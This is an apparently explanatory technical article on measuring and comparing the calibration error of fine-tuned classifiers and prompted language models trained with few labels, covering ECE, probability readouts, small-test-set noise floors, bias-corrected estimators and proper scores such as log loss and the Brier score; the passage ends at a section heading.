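# Calibration error of fine-tuned classifiers and text generators with little training data, and when to recalibrate them

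## What calibration error is and which models are compared

A model is calibrated when the probabilities it gives its answers match how often those answers are correct. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% probability should be correct. Calibration error is the size of the gap between probability and accuracy. It matters when people act on the probability as well as the answer, such as when a hospital sends every automatic diagnosis code with a probability below 90% to a human coder.

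A team that wants to sort complaints or news items into fixed categories often has only a few hundred labelled examples. It can fine-tune a classifier, which means taking a network already trained on a large body of text and training it further on those examples. It can also prompt a language model (ask it the question in words), with or without further training. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) tested both approaches on 13 published tasks with 500 training labels and a validation set. They measured how much of the performance gap each approach closed between a prompted model with no labels and the method in each task's original paper. Fine-tuned encoders, which are mid-sized networks that read a text and score the labels, closed a median 59% of the gap. A 27-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on the same labels closed 97%.

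Those percentages measure task performance, such as accuracy, and a model that scores well may still give poor probabilities. For the prompted model, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.206, and a one-number correction fitted on 400 items reduced it to 0.048. Many language models also answer in plain text without a probability. Estienne, Vera and colleagues point out in *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks* that this limits their use where a wrong answer has serious consequences.

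### Confidence, accuracy and ECE

Confidence is the probability a model gives to the answer it chooses, and accuracy is the share of its answers that are right. A model is overconfident when its mean confidence exceeds its accuracy and underconfident in the opposite case. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

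where Ŷ is the chosen label, Y the true one and P̂ the confidence. Nobody can check this equation directly, since a test set rarely holds more than one prediction at a confidence of exactly 0.8137. The usual way round the problem is to group predictions of similar confidence into bins and compare averages. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

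where n is the number of predictions, M the number of bins, |B_m| the number of predictions in bin m, and acc and conf the accuracy and mean confidence there.

Suppose a model makes ten predictions on a task with two labels, so that its confidence never falls below 0.5.

| Confidence | Predictions | Mean confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 4 | 0.60 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
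| above 0.75 | 6 | 0.90 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.23 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.233, or 0.20, which papers also write as 20% or 20 points. Across all ten predictions, mean confidence is 0.78 and accuracy is 0.70, so the model is overconfident by only 0.08 overall. The ECE is larger because it uses the absolute value of each bin's gap, so underconfidence in the lower bin does not cancel overconfidence in the upper one. One more correct answer among the six confident ones would have halved the ECE to 0.10. The estimate also tends to be too high on small test sets.

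This form of ECE evaluates only the probability of the chosen label. Class-wise calibration is a stricter standard that requires every label's probabilities to match its frequency. The difference matters most when several labels can apply to one text. Henning, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) warn in *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* that pooling all labels can let overconfidence on one label mask underconfidence on another, so a user may trust a badly miscalibrated score for a medical code.

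A model can have a low ECE and still not be useful. If 90% of a company's messages are harmless, a model that labels every message harmless with 90% confidence has an accuracy of 90% and an ECE of zero, but it can't help the company decide which messages to check because it gives them all the same score. An accurate model can also have a high ECE. A model that is right 95% of the time but gives every answer a confidence of 70% has an ECE of 0.25.

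Real models can also be more accurate but worse calibrated. Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained an older convolutional network and BERT, a pre-trained text encoder, on 15 categories of newsgroup posts. BERT had higher accuracy (87.4% versus 83.9%) but also higher ECE (9.5% versus 4.0%). A team could still reasonably prefer BERT, because a correction after training can often fix its probabilities without changing the predicted labels, but can't make the convolutional network as accurate as BERT.

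### How the models produce probabilities

A fine-tuned classifier ends in an output layer that computes one number for each label, called a logit, which can take any value. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Tripling the logits to 6, 3 and 0 keeps the labels in the same order but raises the top probability to 0.95. Because accuracy depends only on the order, rescaling the logits this way changes confidence but not accuracy. Temperature scaling, the correction that Šuppa and Kopčan fitted, rescales the logits by dividing them all by one number.

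Training usually minimises log loss, also called cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true label, averaged over examples. If the first label is true, the loss is 0.41 with the smaller logits and 0.05 with the tripled ones. If the third label is true, the losses are 2.41 and 6.05. Greater confidence therefore lowers log loss when the answer is right and raises it heavily when the answer is wrong.

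A text generator uses the same softmax, but over a vocabulary of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) note in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that the probabilities it gives to the tokens A, B, C and D after a multiple-choice question already amount to a classifier's output. Token probabilities can't be used this directly when the answer is a whole sentence, because many wordings carry the same meaning.

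Both kinds of model are first pre-trained on large amounts of unlabelled text. They learn to predict the next token or, in BERT's case, hidden words. A language model at this stage is called a base model. Developers then usually train it to follow instructions and give answers people prefer, which makes it a post-trained model.

The team's labelled examples can enter at different points:

- Fine-tuning continues the training on them and changes the network's weights. LoRA, a cheaper variant, trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. It is no remedy for miscalibration in itself: *HypeLoRA* (2026) compared it with full fine-tuning of the encoder RoBERTa and found lower ECE with LoRA on two language tasks and higher ECE on two others.
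- In-context examples go into the prompt, and the weights stay as they are. Gundem, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning*, describe how such predictions often lean systematically towards some labels.
- Zero-shot use involves no labelled examples at all, only a description of the task.

For models that predict a quantity (such as a price) rather than a label, calibration concerns how often the true value falls within a stated range.

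### Two meanings of "generative"

The word "generative" is confusing because it describes two different ways of classifying. A text generator reads the text and then produces the label, so its probability is P(label | text). A generative classifier computes how probable the text is under each label, P(text | label), multiplies that by the label's frequency, P(label), and picks the label with the highest product. For a film review, it computes how likely those exact words are in a positive review and in a negative one.

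In *Generative or Discriminative?*, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built both versions from the same kind of network by placing the label either before or after the text. With the label first, the network is a generative classifier and needs one pass for each candidate label. With the label last, it needs only one pass, and they call it "pseudo-generative". With little training data, the larger label-first networks were better calibrated than the label-last ones on seven of nine datasets. However, Kasa and colleagues trained all their networks from scratch, so the result may not apply to a pre-trained language model prompted for a label. Advice that "generative models do better with few labels" is often based on work about generative classifiers and offers little guidance on prompting a chatbot.

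### Why log loss favours calibration, and where this fails

Log loss is a proper loss, meaning its expected value is lowest when the stated probability equals the true one. Nakkiran and colleagues illustrate this with a model that is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them. On a task with two labels, the average log loss for that group is 0.696. Lowering the confidence to 60% reduces the loss to 0.673 without changing any answers. A miscalibrated model's loss can therefore always be reduced by a simple adjustment to its confidence, and training on log loss should find that adjustment.

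Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) proved in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function applied to its output probabilities can lower its expected loss (for losses with a single best answer, such as log loss). The model need not be close to the best possible one, but it must be flexible enough to make the improvement. Their counterexample is a logistic regression with one input and two classes that overlap in the middle of the input's range. The true probability jumps from 0 to 0.5 and then to 1, but logistic regression can only fit a smooth curve, so it is miscalibrated even at its lowest loss. Deep networks are flexible enough to avoid this particular problem.

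The theorem concerns the loss on the whole population of cases, whereas training lowers the loss on the training examples, and this is a more serious gap for a small project. With a few hundred examples, a large network can soon label all of them correctly. As Guo and colleagues describe, it can then still reduce its training loss by raising its confidence, just as tripling the logits cut the loss from 0.41 to 0.05. New examples get the same inflated confidence, including those the network gets wrong. Stopping training earlier can leave the network making more errors. In one of Guo and colleagues' image networks, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse.

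In *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) split the ECE on new data into the ECE on the training set and the difference between the two. Across many kinds of image network, the training-set ECE was close to zero, and the difference stayed below the generalisation gap, which is the gap between the error rates on new and on training data. When they trained networks on between 500 and 10,000 images until the networks fitted them all, ECE rose in step with test error. The two become equal in the limit where a network gives every answer 100% confidence. If such a network gets 15% of its answers wrong, its ECE is 15%.

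The bound gives only a maximum, and it comes from image networks without pre-training. A pre-trained text model may learn a task well from few examples, keep its generalisation gap small and so remain fairly well calibrated. Overfitting also doesn't fully explain poor calibration. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, call it the usual explanation but cite theoretical results in which calibration gets worse and then better, or the reverse, as models grow relative to their data. Training set size is also a poor guide to calibration. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports an ECE of 9.6% for an encoder trained on a tenth of the data and 4.1% for one trained on a fifth. With all the data, mean confidence was still 6.6 points above accuracy, and the differences between training set sizes were no larger than the spread between repeated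 runs.

For language models, the argument applies to pre-training, where data are plentiful and the loss is log loss on text. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, but that instruction training by reinforcement learning destroyed their calibration. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports an uncorrected ECE on medical exam questions of 23 points for the post-trained Llama-3-8B and 50 points for Gemma3-4B. Commercial chatbots almost always use post-trained models.

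### How the picture changed after 2017

Neural networks were considered well calibrated in 2005, but Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that newer ones were not. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, a five-layer network from the 1990s had an ECE of 4.9%, while a far more accurate 110-layer network had 16.5%. They linked the change to larger networks and weaker regularisation (the restraints that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely), but did not claim to have proved the cause. According to Carrell and colleagues, the newer image models tested in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) were better calibrated than their predecessors. In an early study of text models, *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on sentence inference, paraphrase detection and commonsense reasoning. They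 found an ECE of only 1.8% to 2.7% on test data from the same source as the training data, and 3.6% to 12.6% on data from elsewhere. They used complete, large training sets, so their figures are weak support for trusting a model fine-tuned on 300 examples. In the same year, Kong and colleagues measured an ECE of 9.5% for BERT and attributed the miscalibration to the combination of very large networks and limited labelled data. *When High Accuracy Hides Poor Calibration*, by Fonseca, Prenassi and colleagues (2026), compared small and large fine-tuned language models with logistic regression on text classification. The language models were better classifiers but remained markedly overconfident.

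## Getting comparable probabilities from classifiers and text generators

To compare the calibration of a fine-tuned classifier and a text generator, a team needs a probability for each label from both. The classifier's softmax covers only the allowed labels, so one pass through the network gives all of these probabilities, and the team doesn't have to choose how to compute them.

A text generator's softmax covers its whole vocabulary, so some of the probability goes to tokens that aren't labels. For example, a model asked whether a film review is positive or negative might give "positive" a probability of 0.30 and "negative" 0.10, with the other 0.60 spread over tokens such as "The", "Mixed" or "bad". Four common ways of getting a confidence from such a model can give very different numbers for the same review.

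| Readout | Confidence in "positive" | Access needed | Cost per text | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renormalised label probability | 0.75 | Token probabilities for every label | One pass for one-token labels, more for longer ones | Fixed list of labels, open model |
| Raw string probability | 0.30 | Token probabilities of the answer | Little beyond producing the answer | Ranking answers when no list of labels exists |
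| Share of repeated samples | Near 0.75 among valid one-word answers | Text only | One full answer per sample | Models that reason before answering |
| Stated confidence | Whatever number the model writes | Text only | One answer, slightly longer | Closed models, especially large ones |

### Renormalising over the allowed labels

Estienne and colleagues write out an answer a_k for each label y_k, such as "Educational Institution", and place it after the prompt p. They then multiply the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

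$$P_{\text{LM}}(a_k \mid p) = \prod_{m=1}^{M_k} P_{\text{LM}}\bigl(a_k(m) \mid a_k(1), \dots, a_k(m-1),\, p\bigr),$$

where M_k is the number of tokens in the answer. Dividing by the total over all K labels gives the probability of the label for the text x:

$$P_{\text{task}}(y_k \mid x) = \frac{P_{\text{LM}}(a_k \mid p)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{\text{LM}}(a_j \mid p)}.$$

For the film review this is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10), or 0.75. When every label is a single token, the result equals a softmax over those tokens' logits. The team supplies the label strings and reads their probabilities, so the model doesn't generate any text. This avoids the problem of one answer having several wordings, such as "Negative" and "The review is negative". The formula can be used before or after fine-tuning, although Estienne and colleagues found that it gave extremely poor probabilities before any adaptation.

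Software usually returns the logarithms of token probabilities, which need to be exponentiated before the division. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) reports that earlier work mistakenly applied a softmax to the probabilities themselves. This would give 0.55 instead of 0.75 in the film example, and would make very small probabilities nearly equal.

The renormalised figure is the probability of "positive" given that the answer is one of the two labels. It would still be 0.75 if the labels had probabilities of only 0.003 and 0.001. A team should therefore also record the total probability on the labels, since a low total suggests that the prompt isn't getting the model to answer in the expected form.

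### How labels, prompts and access change the number

Some of the discarded probability may belong to words that mean the same as a label. *The Silent Vote* (2026) gives the example of a text that a model would call "thrilling" when the only labels are Joy and Sadness. The probability on "thrilling" is discarded, and the probabilities of the remaining labels come out too high. In the film example, if 0.35 of the missing 0.60 was on "bad" and 0.05 on "good", counting those words with their labels gives 0.45 for negative and 0.35 for positive. The answer then changes from 75% positive to 56% negative. *The Silent Vote* proposes adding up the probabilities of tokens close in meaning to each label. Listing the labels in the prompt and asking for exactly one of them is simpler and should leave less probability outside the list.

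The choice of label words affects the probabilities, even between synonyms. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, point out that a model choosing between "good" and "atrocious" will lean towards "good" because it has seen that word more often. They also show that label length has a separate effect, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. In their tests on Yahoo questions, Llama 3.1 8B greatly over-predicted short labels such as "Health" and "Sports".

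Taking the geometric mean of a label's token probabilities, a common way to adjust for length, creates a different bias, towards labels whose later tokens are easy to predict from the first. If "Sports" has a probability of 0.20 and the three tokens of "Business & Finance" have 0.15, 0.90 and 0.99, the product for the longer label is 0.134, so "Sports" ranks first with a renormalised probability of 0.60. With the geometric mean, the longer label gets 0.51 and ranks first with a renormalised probability of 0.72. Across eight datasets with Llama 3.1 8B, length normalisation hardly changed the average F1, a measure of classification quality (54.2 without it, 54.7 with it).

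Reading only the first token of each label avoids multiplying token probabilities but can't separate "very positive" from "very negative". *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) handles labels that share a beginning by arranging their tokens in a tree and computing the probabilities along its branches. A team can also list the labels in the prompt as options A, B and C and read the probability of each letter, which gives every label the same length.

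Even the probabilities of answer letters depend on small details of the prompt template. Prompts often end in "Answer:", and tokenisers have separate tokens for "D" and for "D" with a space in front. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Using the token with the space lowered the ECE of the base model Gemma 3 4B from 7.4% to 1.7%, and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 2.6% to 0.5%. The post-trained version of Gemma 3 4B had an ECE of about 20% with either token, so its miscalibration had another cause. Moving the options in front of the question raised Llama's ECE from 0.5% to 2.7% and cut its accuracy from 64% to 48%.

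Many hosted models return probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, or for none. A label outside the top 20 has a small but unknown probability. *MoVa* (2025), which classifies texts by the moral values they express, gives the chosen label a confidence of 1.0 when the opposite label is missing from the 20, which makes the log loss infinite if the choice is wrong. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) instead gives missing options a capped share of the probability that the 20 tokens leave over. If no option appears, it assigns them all equal probabilities. This avoids zeros, but the confidence on such items comes from the fallback rule rather than the model.

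### Raw string probabilities and repeated samples

The raw figure of 0.30 is the probability that the model begins its answer with "positive", but it is far too low as a probability that the review is positive. If a model typically gave 0.30 to its answer and got every review right, it would look underconfident by 70 percentage points. Raw probabilities are mainly useful when the answer is free text and there is no list of labels to renormalise over, and even then they depend heavily on the prompt.

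Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured how a model's confidence in an answer depends on the prompt, using five post-trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets. They kept each answer fixed and computed the geometric mean of its token probabilities, once after the bare question and once after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a guess and a probability. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt. The average ECE was almost identical (0.309 and 0.308), but the models were underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset after the bare question and overconfident in all 20 after the original prompt.

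Repeated sampling needs only the model's text. The team asks the same question several times and uses the share of answers that agree as the probability. A program can count replies such as "The review is positive", which label-string probabilities miss. For open questions, someone must first group answers that mean the same thing. The share is a rough estimate unless the team takes many samples. With ten valid answers and a true share of 0.75, its standard error is 0.14.

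The sampling temperature also changes the confidence estimated from repeated samples. For two one-token labels, a temperature of 0.5 squares the ratio between their probabilities, so 3 to 1 becomes 9 to 1 and the more likely label's expected share of samples rises from 0.75 to 0.90. At temperature zero, repeated samples are normally identical, so the confidence is 1.0 for every input.

Sampling makes most sense for models that reason before they answer. Once the reasoning has settled on option B, the model gives the token "B" a probability close to 1, whether or not the reasoning was sound. In *System1-Arena*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) saw this effect when they let Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, reason for up to 2,048 tokens. Accuracy rose from 70.2% to 75.6%, but mean confidence rose from 81.4% to 97.4%. New samples can follow different lines of reasoning and reach different answers,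 and a single token probability doesn't show that disagreement.

A related method varies the prompt instead of drawing new samples. Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, asked 12 open models yes/no questions about whether one variable directly causes another. They asked each question with five prompts and used the share that agreed with the majority answer as the confidence. For the smaller models, the calibration error was 0.038 with agreement and 0.226 with label-token probabilities. They squared the gaps, so these figures aren't comparable with the ECE used elsewhere. The advantage was not statistically significant over six datasets. The methods also did not score the same answers. The majority answers were right 75.5% of the time, against 54.9% for the label-token answers, so part of the difference in calibration error may come from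 better answers.

### Stated confidence compared with token probabilities

The easiest way to get a probability from a model that returns only text is to ask for one, either for its chosen answer or for every label. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) asks for a probability for each category and rejects replies whose numbers don't add up to one. Chen and colleagues instead divide each number by the total, so they would keep a reply whose numbers add up to 1.2.

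Small models are poor at stating their confidence. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), post-trained models of 3 to 9 billion parameters state almost maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The spread of their token probabilities separates right from wrong answers much better. Kumar and colleagues found that stated confidence was higher on wrong answers than on right ones more often than not, while label-token probabilities separated the two somewhat better than chance. In preliminary tests for *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026), renormalised probabilities of the letters A to D were more consistently calibrated than stated probabilities.

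Larger models can do much better. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 commercial models 200 unpublished four-option questions and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five of the 15 models scored worse than random guessing. The small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored worst, at 0.367, and gave nearly all its answers a confidence near 25% or above 80%.

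Token probabilities from a strong open model can also be poorly calibrated. Chen and colleagues gave 78,362 questions to a range of models, using stated probabilities for closed models and label-token probabilities for open ones. Gemma-4-31B, the most accurate open model, was right 73.9% of the time but gave its chosen label a probability of at least 0.999 on 87% of questions. Its Brier score, summed over all options and so ranging from 0 to 2, was 0.474. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.232 with stated probabilities. Because these are different models, the gap can't be attributed solely to how the probabilities were obtained.

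The same benchmark also compares two ways of getting probabilities from one model, GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI offers Luna as an ordinary text generator and through its Decisions API, which returns a probability for each option without producing text. The API had a better Brier score than Luna's stated probabilities (0.424 against 0.461) and took 0.14 seconds per request instead of 1.28, but its accuracy was lower (68.6% against 71.2%).

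In Kim and Kang's results, the prompt determined whether stated confidence or token probabilities better separated right answers from wrong ones. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has a higher score than a random wrong one. On the same answers, stated confidence scored 0.702, while token probabilities scored 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the original prompt. Most of the increase came from the wording of the instruction.

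For a team with a fixed list of labels and access to token probabilities, the renormalised readout is the better starting point. It takes a single pass with one-token labels and gives finely graded scores. Stated numbers often bunch at a few values, and a later correction can't separate answers with the same score. For a large closed model, stated confidence is a reasonable choice if the team checks it on its own task. The two methods can also be combined when a model writes its confidence as a decimal. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reads the probabilities of the ten possible digits after "0." and takes a weighted average of the values they stand for. If 9 has a probability of 0.6 and 7 has 0.4, the result is 0.87, using the midpoints 0.95 and 0.75.

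### Rules for a fair comparison

A comparison between a classifier and a text generator should hold the following fixed:

- Both models choose from the same label set. If the prompt also allows "unclear" and the classifier has no such label, they are doing different tasks.
- Both are scored on the same test items, with one rule for failed replies. ffrench-Constant and colleagues count a refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would flatter models that refuse the hardest questions. *Beyond Hard Labels* keeps only the items for which all its models gave valid replies.
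- Both have the same training rows available. Estienne and colleagues repeat their experiments with five or nine random draws of the rows, and any method that needs validation data must take it from the same allowance. In-context examples and labels used to choose a prompt count towards that allowance too.
- Both get the same tuning effort. Trying 20 learning rates for the classifier and one prompt for the generator favours the classifier. Nikas and colleagues choose settings separately for each model and readout, on data that they keep apart from the test items.
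- The team declares the readout before comparing results. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. Kim and Kang also recommend reporting the full prompt, the way of combining token probabilities, the rule for marking answers correct and the bins used for ECE. The prompt should be the one the team will use in practice, since a correction that they fitted under one prompt did not carry over to another.

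## Measuring calibration error with few test examples

A team with only a few hundred labels can spare few of them for testing, and ECE is unreliable on a small test set. It comes out above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model, and it changes with the number of bins and the model's accuracy. Log loss and the Brier score need no bins, but they measure more than calibration.

### The noise floor

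Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 40 answers a confidence of 0.9. On average 36 of them are right, but a given set of 40 may well have 34 or 38 right, a measured gap of 0.05 in either direction. ECE takes the absolute value of each bin's gap, so chance gaps in different bins add up instead of cancelling.

The expected size of this effect follows from the binomial distribution. If n test items fill M equal-count bins, each bin holds n/M items. When a calibrated model's confidence in a bin is close to p, the accuracy measured there has a standard deviation of

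$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n/M}} = \sqrt{\frac{M}{n}}\,\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

The gap between accuracy and confidence roughly follows a normal distribution with mean zero. The absolute value of such a quantity averages √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. All bins have equal weight, so the average ECE of a perfectly calibrated model is about

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{floor}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{M}{n}}\,\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

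With 400 test items, ten bins and a confidence of 0.9, the floor is 0.80 × 0.158 × 0.3, or 0.038. The formula assumes the same confidence in every bin, and the floor is somewhat lower when confidence varies.

| Test items | 5 bins, confidence 0.9 | 10 bins, confidence 0.9 | 10 bins, confidence 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.054 | 0.076 | 0.116 |
| 400 | 0.027 | 0.038 | 0.058 |
| 1,000 | 0.017 | 0.024 | 0.037 |
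| 5,000 | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.016 |

Sampling noise gives even a perfectly calibrated model a nonzero ECE, and halving its average value takes four times as many test items. Individual results also vary around that average. With 400 items, ten bins and a confidence of 0.9, most perfectly calibrated models would score between 0.02 and 0.056, so an ECE of 0.05 would not be evidence of miscalibration.

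Subtracting the floor from a measured ECE doesn't correct it, because chance adds less to the ECE as the true error grows. In the same example, if the true error in every bin is 0.05, the expected ECE is 0.057. If the true error is 0.10, the expected ECE is 0.101, and subtracting the floor of 0.038 would understate the true error by more than a third.

A team can estimate the ECE floor for a particular model by simulation. The team keeps the model's confidences, marks each answer right at random with probability equal to the model's confidence in it, and computes the ECE. Repeating this a thousand times gives the range of ECEs that a perfectly calibrated model with those confidences would produce on a test set of that size.

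### Bins and other estimators

Equal-width bins divide the confidence scale into fixed ranges, such as 0.8 to 0.9, while equal-count bins sort the predictions by confidence and divide them into groups of the same size. The choice matters for fine-tuned models because they often give most of their answers more than 90% confidence. With ten equal-width bins, 360 of 400 predictions may land in the top bin, where overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel. Suppose half of those 360 have a confidence of 0.91 and are right 97% of the time, while the other half have a confidence of 0.99 and are right 91% of the time. The bin's mean confidence is 0.95 and its accuracy is 0.94, so the measured gap is only 0.01, although the two halves are off by 0.06 and 0.08. Ten equal-count bins would hold 40 predictions each and mostly separate the two halves.

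Binning can therefore make ECE too low, while small bins make it too high. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* compared image networks from one family after temperature scaling. ECE changed almost linearly with the error rate, but whether it rose or fell with more errors depended on the number of bins. More bins raise the noise floor, especially for models with accuracy near 50%. The study's main results use 100 equal-count bins on about 40,000 images. With 400 test items, each of 100 bins would hold only four.

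Several estimators try to remove the upward bias. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, work with squared gaps and subtract an estimate of the part due to chance. For a bin with n_m items, the corrected value is

$$(\text{acc} - \text{conf})^2 - \frac{\text{acc}\,(1-\text{acc})}{n_m - 1}.$$

For a bin of 40 answers with a mean confidence of 0.90 and 34 correct answers, the squared gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.0025 and the correction is 0.0033. Subtracting the correction gives a slightly negative result, so the gap is no larger than chance would explain. The estimator averages these results over the bins. It therefore measures squared error, and even its square root isn't comparable with ordinary ECE.

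The method in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) adds equal-count bins for as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. With few test items, random variation soon breaks this pattern, so the method stops at a small number of bins. Smooth ECE uses no bins. It averages the gaps between confidence and correctness over predictions with similar confidence, giving less weight to more distant ones. A small change in confidence therefore doesn't make the result jump, as it can when a prediction moves from one bin to another. On a small test set, smooth ECE still tends to be above zero for a calibrated model.

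These methods can't recover detail that 400 labels don't contain, but the same labels can show fairly precisely whether the model is overconfident on average. For a calibrated model with a confidence of 0.9, the difference between mean confidence and accuracy has a standard error of 0.015 on 400 items and no upward bias. This difference misses overconfidence on some items that cancels underconfidence on others, but *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* notes that average over- or underconfidence typically accounts for much of a model's miscalibration. With a small test set, a team should check this difference before ECE.

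### Intervals and repeated runs

A bootstrap interval shows how much a score depends on the particular test items. The team draws n items from its test set with replacement, recomputes the score, repeats this about 1,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results. For a well-calibrated model, the interval around ECE is misleading because resampling adds a second layer of noise. With 400 items, ten bins and a confidence of 0.9, the resampled ECEs of a perfectly calibrated model average about 0.054, above its floor of 0.038. The interval almost never reaches zero.

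The bootstrap is more useful for comparing two models. The team scores both on the same resampled items and records the difference each time. If the models have similar accuracy and confidence, their noise floors largely cancel. For log loss and the Brier score, which are averages over test items, the ordinary interval does not have this bias.

Resampling the test set doesn't measure the variation between training runs, which can be large with few labels. Estienne and colleagues used nine random draws of training rows instead of five on SST-2 (film reviews) and AG News (news articles) because results there were noisier. They report the median and quartiles. A team that trains only one model to deploy can't ensure that it will match the median run, but can use the quartiles to judge how far it may be from the published figure.

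### The chosen label, each label or all probabilities together

Ordinary ECE measures calibration for the chosen label only (top-label calibration). Class-wise calibration covers every label k and its probability q_k:

$$P(Y = k \mid q_k = p) = p.$$

Full-distribution calibration is stricter still, because it considers all the probabilities q = (q_1, …, q_K) at once:

$$P(Y = k \mid q) = q_k \quad \text{for every label } k.$$

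Suppose a news classifier gives each of 100 articles the probabilities 0.6 for sport, 0.3 for business and 0.1 for politics, and that 60 are about sport, 10 about business and 30 about politics. Its confidence in "sport" is exactly right. But an editor who uses the second-highest probability to choose a backup category would pick business, when politics is three times as common.

The stricter definitions need more data. One of Estienne and colleagues' tasks has 77 labels and 1,000 test items, or about 13 per label. The usual class-wise score, which averages the ECE over labels, is also always small when there are many labels. A single label's ECE can't exceed its mean probability plus its frequency. Those sums add up to 2 over all K labels, so the average can't exceed 2/K, or 0.026 for 77 labels, however bad the probabilities are. A class-wise score is therefore hard to interpret without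 the number of labels, and it isn't comparable with a top-label ECE.

### Accuracy, class frequencies and proper scores

ECE tends to fall as accuracy rises, even when the probabilities don't change. If a model gives every answer 97% confidence, its ECE is 0.12 when its accuracy is 85% and 0.07 when its accuracy is 90%. A model that ignores its input can also have a low ECE, like the earlier one that labeled every message harmless. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (Ferrer and Ramos, 2024) shows that a model that always outputs the class frequencies is perfectly calibrated.

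Proper scores give such a model no advantage over one that separates the classes. The most common proper scores are log loss and the Brier score. Some papers sum the Brier score's squared differences over all labels, while Ferrer and Ramos also divide by the number of labels, so published values can differ by that factor.

Log loss is hard to interpret without a reference point, because its size depends on the number of labels and their frequencies. Normalised cross-entropy (NCE) divides it by the log loss of a system that only knows the frequencies f_k:

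$$\text{NCE} = \frac{\text{log loss}}{-\sum_{k} f_k \ln f_k}.$$

A value of 1.0 means that the model does no better than the class frequencies, and a higher value means that it does worse.

To see how these scores differ from ECE, suppose 10 of 100 messages are harmful. A filter gives 10 messages a 95% probability of being harmful, and 8 of them are. It gives each of the other 90 a probability of 0.5%, and 2 of those are harmful.

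| Model | ECE | Log loss | NCE | Brier score (probability of "harmful") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always states 10% harmful | 0.00 | 0.325 | 1.00 | 0.090 |
| Filter | 0.03 | 0.174 | 0.54 | 0.038 |
| Filter, stating the observed frequencies of 80% and 2.2% | 0.00 | 0.146 | 0.45 | 0.036 |

By ECE, the constant model beats the original filter. By log loss and the Brier score, it is clearly the worst of the three.

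On a small test set, proper scores can also depend heavily on a few examples. The two harmful messages that the filter missed account for 61% of its total log loss. Its log loss on the 100 test items is 0.174, with a standard error of about 0.08. The Brier score limits how much one confident mistake can count, whereas log loss has no upper limit. Estienne and colleagues prefer log loss because they want a heavy penalty for extreme errors in high-stakes uses. A team with few test items should report both scores, because a difference that appears only in log loss may come from two or three texts.

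### The argument for ranking models by proper scores

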